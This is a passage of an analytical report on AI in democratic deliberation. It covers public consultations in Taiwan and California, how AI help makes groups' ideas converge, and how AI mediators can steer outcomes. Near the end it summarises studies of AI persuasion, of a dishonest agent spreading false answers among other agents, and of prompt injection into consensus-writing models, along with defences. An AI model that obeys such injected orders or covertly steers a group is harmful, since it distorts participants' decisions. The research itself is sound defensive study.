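In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should make it easier for people to deliberate without replacing their judgment. The best reply is that the alternative to delegating to an AI agent is often having no say at all. An agent could take part in hundreds of consultations that its user has no time for. It might also discuss confidential information that a government or AI company could not show the public, such as details of a security flaw. But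 when people can spend an hour on a decision, the evidence favours letting them take part themselves.

### What authorities did with the results

Governments mostly use AI for simpler tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a review, conducted with the OECD, of 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were sorting and summarising comments, answering questions through chatbots, and translation.

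The best-known consultation of this kind predates language models. Taiwanese civic-technology volunteers and the government launched vTaiwan after student protesters occupied the legislature in 2014. In 2015, vTaiwan used Polis to consult the public about Uber, whose drivers lacked taxi licences. Participants split into groups for and against the company, but about 95 percent agreed that the government should push the taxi industry to match Uber's quality. Officials then discussed the results with Uber and taxi representatives in a livestreamed meeting. In 2016, the transport ministry created a new category of app-based taxi.

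Uber left Taiwan in February 2017 after the government raised the fines for unlicensed services, and returned two months later using licensed rental-car companies. The consultation helped shape the rules, but the government had to enforce them to make Uber comply.

In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county cast more than a million votes on Polis about the area's next 25 years. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise their ideas. The results informed a long-range plan but did not bind local officials.

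Engaged California, a state programme, has gone further in linking consultation to state policy. Its first pilot, in 2025, invited more than 3,000 people affected by the Los Angeles fires to help plan the recovery. Participants left over 2,500 comments, cast 3,977 votes and settled on five top needs, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. In a second pilot, more than 1,450 state employees suggested ways to make government more efficient, and the programme sorted their ideas into 10 themes. The office doesn't say how much of this work AI did.

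In May 2026, California invited every resident to say how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do about it. It promised to follow this with live discussions among a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce, and then a report (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Two weeks later, in an executive order on AI and jobs, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable".

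The report came out on October 13. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Newsom had already signed new AI protections on September 30 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Officials may have seen some of the public's responses before then, but the finished report came too late to influence those laws.

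In November, Newsom released recommendations that bear more directly on the AI race. The state would set mandatory safety standards, could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains that the Government Operations Agency developed the recommendations with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The same agency helps run Engaged California, and the proposals fit the public's wish for accountability and safety rules, but that doesn't show that the consultation changed them. To find out, researchers would need to compare drafts written before and after officials saw the public's responses.

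### The case for assemblies on AI

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and a participant in vTaiwan, is among the best-known advocates of these methods. Tang also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, on "Alignment Assemblies", online forums that TIME described as a way for ordinary people to weigh in on the uses and regulation of AI. Frazier (2026), introducing an October 2026 interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues that demand for AI regulation has surged but that polls give only a broad idea of which proposals people would accept. An assembly could hear evidence, weigh one proposal against another and explain its choice. On this view, California's three broad themes are a starting point, and a judgment about a particular rule would be more useful.

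Supporters also point to Taiwan. The introduction to Graham's interview *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine* credits Tang with helping to push trust in government from single digits to 70 percent. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and controlled the early spread of COVID-19 unusually well, so the increase is weak evidence that the consultations raised trust.

Tang doesn't want assemblies to slow all AI. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang says applications known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power should move to them from systems nobody understands. This could relieve some benefit pressure, because people would still get useful products while developers held back the riskiest systems. It would not satisfy people who believe only those systems can deliver the cures they want.

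In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore believes it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Its independence would make it harder for a company or government to capture, but would also mean that nobody was obliged to carry out its decisions.

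### From an agreed text to a decision

Leighninger (2026) draws on more than three decades of experience with assemblies and similar processes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, an article for the US-based National Civic League. He finds that technically excellent processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that are not acted on, while more modest ones sometimes change policy for reasons unrelated to their quality. A better AI facilitator would therefore not be enough by itself to get recommendations adopted.

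A process is more likely to get its results adopted if its sponsor has the authority to act and commits in advance. Leighninger reports that officials tend to follow through more often when they have promised beforehand to put recommendations to a vote or answer them publicly by a deadline. On Taiwan's petition site, Join, the responsible agency must respond to any petition that gathers 5,000 signatures within 60 days. California's phrase "to the extent practicable" is weaker, because it lets each agency decide how much to use. A duty to respond doesn't force an agency to agree, but it lets the public see when the agency has broken the rule by staying silent, and challenge the reasons it gives when it answers.

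Citizens can reach a view after a few months of organising and a few days of deliberation, but legislation on a large issue may take years, and public interest may have faded by then. Leighninger suggests making deliberation a regular part of the political calendar. Oregon, for example, has had panels of citizens review ballot measures before elections. Voters who merely knew about the panels' work felt differently about their own political influence.

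Elected officials answer to all voters, most of whom never joined the assembly. Leighninger therefore thinks a process often needs a critical mass of people who at least follow it or answer a survey. Polis and AI representatives could help provide this wider audience, but even a thousand agents put little pressure on a politician if their users don't know what the agents said.

The people who can block a decision also need a reason to accept it. In Taiwan, Uber and the taxi industry joined the talks, and the government could fine whoever broke the resulting rules. An assembly on frontier AI would have to influence companies that own the computing power and governments that may regard it as a source of national strength. A state that sponsors an assembly can turn the assembly's conclusions into law for the companies it regulates, but developers elsewhere can ignore them unless their own governments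 adopt them or the developers help write them and have something to lose by walking away.

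## Checking whether AI help makes groups think alike

If five advisers study a proposed AI treaty separately and all conclude that it would work, their agreement is evidence that it would. But that agreement may be little stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion if all five began by asking the same chatbot.

### How members can improve while the group gets worse

Suppose a treaty's inspectors will have to visit 100 data centres, but nobody knows the number yet. Five experts estimate 80, 90, 105, 115 and 135. Their average is 105, which is closer to the truth than four of the five. An identity explains why averaging helps:

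squared error of the group average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Now suppose an AI adviser suggests 110, and every expert moves their estimate halfway towards it.

| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 90, 105, 115, 135 | 95, 100, 107.5, 112.5, 122.5 |
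| Group average | 105 | 107.5 |
| Average squared individual error | 395 | 148.75 |
| Variance | 370 | 92.5 |
| Squared error of the group average | 25 | 56.25 |

Four of the five experts are now closer to the truth, but the group's average is further from it. Before the advice, the low estimates largely cancelled out the high ones. The adviser's estimate was too high, so the advice pushed the average up.

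The group average got worse because the adviser was wrong, not because the estimates became less varied. If the adviser had suggested any number between 85 and 105, the average would have been at least as accurate as before. Variety also doesn't help by itself. If each expert had started twice as far from 105, the variance would have been 1,480 and the average individual error 1,505, but the group would still have been off by 5. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) found no significant correlation between the spread of a crowd's estimates and the accuracy of their average.

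What a group needs is for its members' mistakes to be unrelated, so that they cancel out. Suppose *n* people make errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. Then:

variance of the group's error = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging a thousand people's estimates reduces the error variance to a thousandth of one person's if their errors are independent, but only to about a fifth if the errors have a correlation of 0.2. Five people with independent errors would do as well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that a crowd of forecasters could similarly become equivalent to the three to five major models its members consult. This would happen only if people deferred to AI and the models made the same mistakes.

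People who share a source of answers seem to share errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 people in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were both wrong 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and each person's accuracy. Pairs who shared only the same training showed no such increase. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so other similarities between teammates could explain some of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that an AI that teaches everyone the same method of reasoning is less risky than one that gives everyone the same answer.

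### Why AI answers resemble one another

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were, with a score of 1 indicating the same meaning. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

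These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so these studies can't show how much more alike the models' answers are than people's. But some ideas do recur across models. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river.

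Companies first train a model to predict text and then tune it to follow instructions. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already very similar after the first stage of tuning. To test whether tuning had created these common answers, they added an unlikely metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, to the tuning data. The model did not adopt it and compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. The model needed five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor to learn it, but only one copy of a likely one. Tuning therefore seems to bring out preferences that models acquired earlier. If companies train on much the same text, switching to another company's model may not restore much variety.

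Shared first drafts pass these preferences on to people. A group that starts by editing an AI's draft may never consider the options the draft left out, even ones that several members would have thought of on their own. AI representatives can make this worse by writing the drafts themselves, as Habermolt's repetitive opinions showed.

Mediators that select for broad approval can also filter out unfamiliar ideas. The Habermas Machine discards drafts that lose its simulated election, so a proposal that only one member understands may never reach the group. Summaries can have a similar effect without any voting. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) drew on 3,000 opinions and 4,500 human judgments of summaries, and found that language models tended to under-represent minority positions. Dissenters can correct this if they see the draft in time, as they did when they critiqued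 the Habermas Machine's drafts.

### Variety within a group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put AI agents and people together in a game of describing an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, players worked in random pairs. Both wrote a description, then saw their partner's and a score for how similar the two were. Chen and colleagues varied the share of AI players and measured how alike the final descriptions were:

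| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| One-eighth | 0.75 |
| One-third | 0.53 |
| Half | 0.59 |
| Three-quarters | 0.73 |

A few AI agents helped people agree, a moderate number made agreement harder, and a large majority restored it. But the groups that agreed most strongly settled on different kinds of descriptions. In groups that were one-eighth AI, 80 percent of the settled descriptions compared the shape to something in the real world, often a sitting rabbit. Only 5 percent did so in groups that were three-quarters AI, where most descriptions listed triangles and squares. Measuring only the strength of consensus would have missed this difference.

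The agents had an advantage because their descriptions were much more alike than people's before the game began, and the agents changed theirs less during it. When agents made up a third of the players, they contributed 61 percent of the words in the final vocabulary. Describing a shape is very different from negotiating a treaty, and the one-eighth condition had only three agents, but assistants could have a similarly disproportionate influence wherever several delegates use ones that start out alike.

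AI does not always make a discussion less varied. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that people's own posts were more varied when AI participated, with an average similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.40 in discussions without AI. Discussions simulated entirely with AI, however, were less varied than human ones. People rarely replied to the AI directly, so it isn't clear how it made their posts more varied.

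In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the gap between a group's most extreme opinions narrowed during discussion in every condition, and it narrowed most in the groups that had prepared with AI. These groups also argued better, so their members may have moved closer together because they understood one another's reasons. In that case, the narrowing would be a benefit of discussion rather than a fault in the AI tool.

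### Variety between groups

An AI tool can leave much disagreement inside each group and still make the groups alike. Suppose 20 states each hold an assembly on AI safety rules. If the assemblies reach different conclusions, the states can try different rules and learn from the results. If every assembly's AI mediator suggests the same rule, members may still argue over it, but the 20 assemblies will have explored few more options than one would.

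In the best-known study, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories alone and showed some of them ideas from an AI. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative, but the stories were more alike. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-analysed the 293 stories. On the published measure, the increase in similarity was 0.56 standard deviations for writers who saw one AI idea. It was still 0.29 to 0.50 with three other embedding models.

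AI help also made people's political proposals more alike. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from countries where the platform offered an AI writing tool with petitions from countries where it didn't. The tool raised the average similarity between petitions by about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The shared shifts of opinion in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly may be another example, but that study had no unaided groups for comparison.

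Similar wording need not mean similar ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code submitted to Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The text of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. Petitions might likewise sound more alike while asking for as many different things as before.

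When AI narrows a group's options, the group may lose good ideas as well as bad ones. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied college admissions essays, unusual uses for household objects, and solutions to a personal problem. They measured how far each person's response lay from the ideas AI usually produces. Responses further from the AI's did better on five of nine outcomes, which included ratings of originality and quality, and about as well on the other four. Pooling answers from 66 models did not fill the gaps in what AI produces. In one of the object tasks, people who worked with GPT-4 also produced a narrower range of ideas than people who worked alone. These responses came from individuals, so they are only indirect evidence about groups.

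### Variety over time

Two studies of successive models seem to disagree. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that models' answers to open-ended prompts had become more similar since 2023. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied 25 measures of content and form to models released from 2024 to 2026. They found that each model's own answers had become more alike, but that different models had become less alike on most measures that changed. Both studies may be right, because Qiu and colleagues also found that models were converging in overall meaning, which embeddings mainly capture. The models differed more in specific content, wording and structure.

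*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated product ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top tenth for appeal to buyers, but were less varied. With few exceptions, the gap in variety was smaller for newer models than for older ones.

It is harder to tell whether people are becoming more alike. Liu earlier reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum grew more similar after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, while liberals' comments on another forum changed much less. Liu and Shu checked this result against 6.06 million comments and found that it depended on comment length. The embedding model gave longer comments higher similarity scores, and conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, when their length levelled off. Replacing each comment with a random one of the same length reproduced 81 percent of the difference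 between the two groups. When Liu and Shu controlled for length, neither group showed a break after ChatGPT's launch.

### Is convergence a problem?

People can agree on an action without sharing beliefs. One government might support inspections of data centres because it fears an accident, and another because it fears its rival. A deal that rests on both reasons may be more durable, since it can survive if one of them is wrong. None of the experiments above directly tested whether AI help can produce this kind of agreement. To test this, researchers would have to record members' votes and reasons separately and check whether the tool made the votes more alike without making the reasons more alike.

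Some convergence also comes from sharing information. In the hiring task described earlier, members who had pooled their facts should all have chosen candidate A. Giving the comparison groups the same facts in an ordinary briefing would separate this effect from homogenization.

### Designs that preserve dissent

The approach with the most evidence is to ask people for their own answers before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments, using over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and an AI judge the case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement.

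Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person sides with that one:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.826

In the real data, separate judgments were more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The method needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice, because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Private answers protect a group from the AI's influence, but not from errors that people and AI already share.

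Private work also helps when people are generating ideas. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to find supporting points for an article. Those who had to think of three points themselves before using GPT-4 produced more ideas than those who used it from the start, and their ideas overlapped less with the AI's.

A group can bring in AI too late, however. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three to design a product, with 15 minutes to search for ideas and 15 to select and develop the best. Teams with AI during the search had about 20 ideas to choose from, while teams without it had about 4. Experts rated the final proposals of teams with AI during the search 0.62 standard deviations more creative than those of teams that had it only during selection. The latter kept generating new options when they should have been choosing.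 They submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in creativity, and some of the AI's text went into their submissions without appearing in the team's chat.

The two findings are compatible if members first write down their own ideas, then consult the AI, and then compare everything as a group. None of these studies tested that full sequence. Huang and colleagues measured the number and quality of ideas, but not whether different teams had similar ideas.

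The evidence for using several models is weaker. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write essays with no AI, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both in different roles. The average similarity of their ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The difference between one assistant and two narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), and it could have come from the different roles instead of the different models. Asking one model for more varied answers is cheaper than using several. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this reliably raised measured diversity, but they did not test whether users' ideas became more varied.

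Using several models can also add to the pressure to conform. In experiments by Tsuchiya and Baba (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026), people advised by a small panel of AIs made more accurate decisions than those advised by one AI, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too heavily on panels that largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

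A minority report, which none of these studies tested, would publish the dissenters' reasons next to the group's decision. Later readers could then see what the group rejected and why, even if the tool failed to change anyone's mind. The dissenters should write or approve the report themselves, because the groups in Lee and colleagues' experiment easily dismissed objections that an AI relayed.

### How to test a tool

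An organisation can find out whether a tool narrows its own groups' thinking by adapting the randomised trial suggested for facilitators, in which some groups work without the tool and members answer privately before and after the discussion:

1. Give every group the same question and the same facts. If the tool looks up new facts, brief the groups without it on them.
2. Ask members for their main reasons as well as their answers. Use a number for the answer where possible, such as a probability or a budget.
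3. Have someone who doesn't know which groups used the tool list the distinct ideas in each answer. Kumar and colleagues had a language model extract three to five key points from each essay, which is faster but needs spot checks by a person.
4. Compare the range of ideas, using the same number of answers from each condition. A simple count treats a rare idea like a common one, so also calculate the effective number of ideas, e^(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each idea's share of all mentions. Four equally common ideas score 4. If one of the four has 85 percent of mentions and the others have 5 percent each, the score is about 1.8.
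5. Shuffle the "tool" and "no tool" labels among whole groups a thousand times. If fewer than about 50 shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling individuals would be misleading, because members of a group influence one another.

For numerical answers, the organisation should separate variety within groups from variety between them. With groups of equal size:

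total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Suppose the members of one unaided group want to spend $20 million and $40 million on safety, and those of another want $60 million and $80 million. The variance is 100 within each group and 400 between the group averages. With the AI tool, one group's members want $30 million and $50 million, and the other's want $40 million and $60 million. The variance within each group is still 100, but the variance between the averages falls to 25. Someone watching only one group's meeting would see as much disagreement as before.

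If there are too many answers to read, researchers can use embeddings instead of the list of ideas. Liu and Shu recommend using an embedding model trained to compare sentences, comparing only texts of similar length, and repeating the analysis with each text replaced by a random one of the same length. If the gap between conditions remains, length explains it and the ideas may not have changed.

Including some questions with known answers will show whether any lost variety came with better decisions. A trial with only a few teams would miss an effect as small as the one Kumar and colleagues found with a single assistant. Because models change with each release, a tool that passes should be retested after every major update.

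## Checking who is steering the outcome

An AI tool can push everyone in a group in the same direction without making their opinions less varied. If a facilitator moved every member of an assembly five points towards stricter AI rules, the spread of opinion would stay the same, so a test for homogenization would miss the shift. A comparison with unaided groups would reveal the shift but not its cause. To find the cause, someone has to examine each step that could change the outcome and identify who controls it.

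### Where an outcome can be moved

A process like the Habermas Machine's has six such points:

| Point of control | Who controls it | What a participant sees |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The organiser, or a model that drafts questions for the organiser | The final wording, without the alternatives |
| The summary of opinions | The developer, through the model and its instructions | The summary, if the tool shows one |
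| The candidate statements | The model that writes them | The few that survive selection |
| The predicted preferences | The developer, and the earlier participants whose rankings trained the model | Usually nothing |
| The voting rule | The developer | The winner, and the rule if someone explains it |
| When to stop | The organiser or developer, who sets the number of rounds | That the session has ended |

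The question put to a group limits what it can agree on. A group asked "Should AI companies slow down?" may never discuss inspections, which would have come up if the question had been worded differently. For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues had a language model generate questions from a few examples, then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. That was sensible in an experiment, but in real politics, whoever can remove questions has considerable power.

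Whoever controls the candidates can decide the result even when the vote is honest. In the group of nine described earlier, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The group chooses A if the mediator shows them only A and B, B if it shows only B and C, and C if it shows only A and C. Each vote would look fair to the members. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system did nothing to make its drafts representative beyond preventing exact duplicates.

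Errors in the predicted preferences are harder to spot, because the simulated election happens out of sight. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English, in which case the election counts votes they would not have cast. An organiser could also affect the outcome by stopping early. The critique round made the original statements more favourable to minorities, so skipping it to save time would have left the text closer to the majority's views.

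### Perceived objectivity

Participants may trust a mediator because they don't realise that people made these choices. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this concern in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a short letter that Science published in May 2025 in response to the Habermas Machine study. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the philosophy research group MINT, they argue that people's judgments of the AI's statements may have depended on how objective they thought the system was. People may have trusted it because they misunderstood design choices, such as how the system ranks statements and how its makers tuned the model. Cohen and Kugelberg therefore want researchers to find out how such perceptions affect the outcome.

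If Cohen and Kugelberg are right, a high endorsement score partly measures people's faith in the machine. Someone might accept a compromise because "the computer worked it out", without knowing that its makers trained it to seek agreement and that another voting rule could have picked a different statement. The letter's title also suggests that a mediator people trust for the wrong reasons could change what they decide as well as how they feel about it.

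The original study gives some support to the first part of the argument. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had written the group statements, but this does not explain how the algorithm chose them. The outside judges also thought the AI's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to represent the writer's own opinion. The judges may have been right, since human mediators have opinions on public policy and may let them show.

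However, people don't always see AI as more neutral. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* compared conversations that participants believed were with an AI or with a person. Participants rated the supposed AI as less neutral (*d* = −0.52). Among those who thought they were talking to an AI, those who most strongly associated machines with objectivity tended to change their beliefs more. Perceived objectivity may therefore strongly influence some members of a group even if the average person is suspicious. These were one-to-one conversations about health, without mediation between opposing sides.

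A direct test would show three sets of groups the same statements. It would tell the first set that a person wrote them, the second that an algorithm did, and the third exactly how the algorithm works and what its makers trained it to do. If endorsement were lower only in the third set, the misunderstanding that worries Cohen and Kugelberg would probably explain the higher endorsement in the other two.

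### How the Habermas Machine's makers tested for bias

In the virtual citizens' assembly, separate groups moved in the same direction on several questions, possibly because the AI favoured one side. To check, Tessler and colleagues used the embedding method described earlier to place each group's opinions and statements on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then calculated the share of statements on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If biased statements had caused the shifts, groups with a higher share should have had more members who moved towards agreement.

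The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (*b* = 0.11, standard error 0.07, *p* = 0.152). Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence against bias in the model. But a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are consistent with either no influence or a moderate one.

The test could also miss several kinds of steering. It relies on differences in lean, so it would miss a model that pushed every group equally far on every question. It counts a statement just past the median the same as one far beyond it. A statement's position on the line also doesn't show which reasons the statement includes. To rule out these effects, researchers would need to give the same questions to groups with different mediators, or with none, and compare the outcomes.

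### How far AI can move opinions

The early evidence came from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards.

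A later study, *Reactive Writers* (2026), helps explain how this can happen to people who are paying attention. Its participants accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect. Still, a mediator that offers a group three drafts could influence the group in a similar way.

AI summaries can shift people's views without any conversation. In a preregistered experiment with 2,004 people, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some participants saw search results topped by an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a publicly debated topic. Their attitudes and support for policies moved towards the summary's position, compared with those of people who saw no summary.

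In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's ratings 11.8 points further than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

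A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the original persuasive effect. Talking to the model was 2.9 points (41 percent) more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. The message's effect is the closer comparison for a mediator that only writes statements, although these messages argued openly for one side.

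Model size affected persuasion less than training did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. They raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9 by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. The Habermas Machine has much the same structure. Its reward model predicts agreement, but an operator could retrain it to predict movement towards a chosen position, and the interface would look the same to participants.

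Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. The study tested models from 2025 and earlier. A more recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports the result stated in its title.

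A mediator can also push people in one direction without anyone intending it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. Most of the models shifted the opinions expressed on most topics. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism, and made posts about atheism less favourable to it.

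Small shifts can grow as people react to one another's edited words. In a model that Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted from sociology, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting view and what they read from others, and the AI moves everything they read towards a fixed point. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives their starting view a weight of 0.2. The AI moves each text a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so the first edit turns 0.5 into 0.53. Opinions settle at the value *x* that satisfies:

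*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.8)

The solution is about 0.59, so the group has moved nearly three times as far as the first edit did. In reality, not every message would pass through the AI, which would weaken the effect.

### Steering in groups

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers secretly told a human group's mediator or facilitator to favour one side. The test would be simple to design. Researchers would give the hidden instruction in a random half of the groups, compare the decisions, ask members whether they had noticed anything, and tell them the truth afterwards. Until someone does this, estimates of the size of the danger have to rely on similar studies.

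In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, nobody told the facilitators to favour a cause, yet groups with a facilitator gave noticeably less to one charity. This difference (*p* < 0.001) remains significant after correcting for the 18 possible comparisons across nine charities and two styles of facilitation. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which opinion varied more. Participants also reported greater trust in the process when a facilitator was present, so their reported trust would not have revealed the facilitator's effect on the result.

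People are also bad at noticing that an AI is present. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) put GPT-5 agents into group discussions disguised as human teammates. Only 23.7 percent of participants grouped with an argumentative agent identified it as an AI, as did 28.8 percent of those grouped with a supportive one. A mediator's lean is probably harder to detect than a fake teammate, since a participant who sees only one mediator has nothing to compare it with. Suspicion may also protect people less as AI becomes common. In Chen and colleagues' shape-description game, people were less willing to adopt the words of partners they took for AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups where most players were AI agents.

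### Gaming by participants

Members can also steer a mediator, most simply by exaggerating. Suppose a mediator chooses the statement with the highest average rating out of ten. Two members give X a 7 and Y a 5, while a third honestly gives X a 4 and Y a 6. X wins with an average of 6. If the third member instead gives X a 0 and Y a 10, Y wins with 6.7. Ranked voting prevents this trick because two of the three still prefer X.

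Ranking does not prevent all manipulation. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that doesn't leave the choice to one person or to chance will sometimes reward a dishonest ballot. In the written stages, a member who knew how much critiques can change a statement could also criticize one they already liked to pull it closer to their own view.

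False claims can spread when AI representatives speak on people's behalf. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) put one dishonest agent into groups of ten AI agents answering questions with known answers. By the end, an average of 44.8 percent of the honest agents had privately adopted the false answer, compared with 0.6 percent in groups without an attacker. Being in a larger group gave agents little protection. On a matched set of questions, 45.6 percent of agents paired alone with the attacker adopted the false answer, compared with 39.3 percent of those in the larger group. The agents also held the false answer privately far more often than they endorsed it in the discussion, so someone who read only the transcript would have underestimated how far it had spread.

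A third method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the AI inside a submission. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested this with opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. The study replaced one person's opinion in each group with an attack, such as an order to ignore everyone else and argue for Scottish independence. Seven small or inexpensive models then wrote consensus statements with and without the attack.

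Attacks favouring a policy turned 79.2 percent of otherwise ambiguous statements, and 58 percent of otherwise opposing ones, into supportive ones. Evenly divided groups were therefore the most vulnerable, and they are also the most likely to want a mediator. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. In nearly every model, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those that suited left-wing pro-independence parties.

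Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Without defences, an attack changed the statement's position 57.9 percent of the time. A separate AI detector caught over 99 percent of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, but deleting the attacks it caught lowered the rate only to 47.7 percent. The model was bad at counting how many people supported each side, so it probably misjudged many groups even after the attack was removed. Rewriting each opinion as a position with a few bullet points brought the rate to 41.6 percent, and training the model to count the positions before writing brought it to 20.2 percent. The full set of defences also changed about 15 percent of statements when nobody had attacked.

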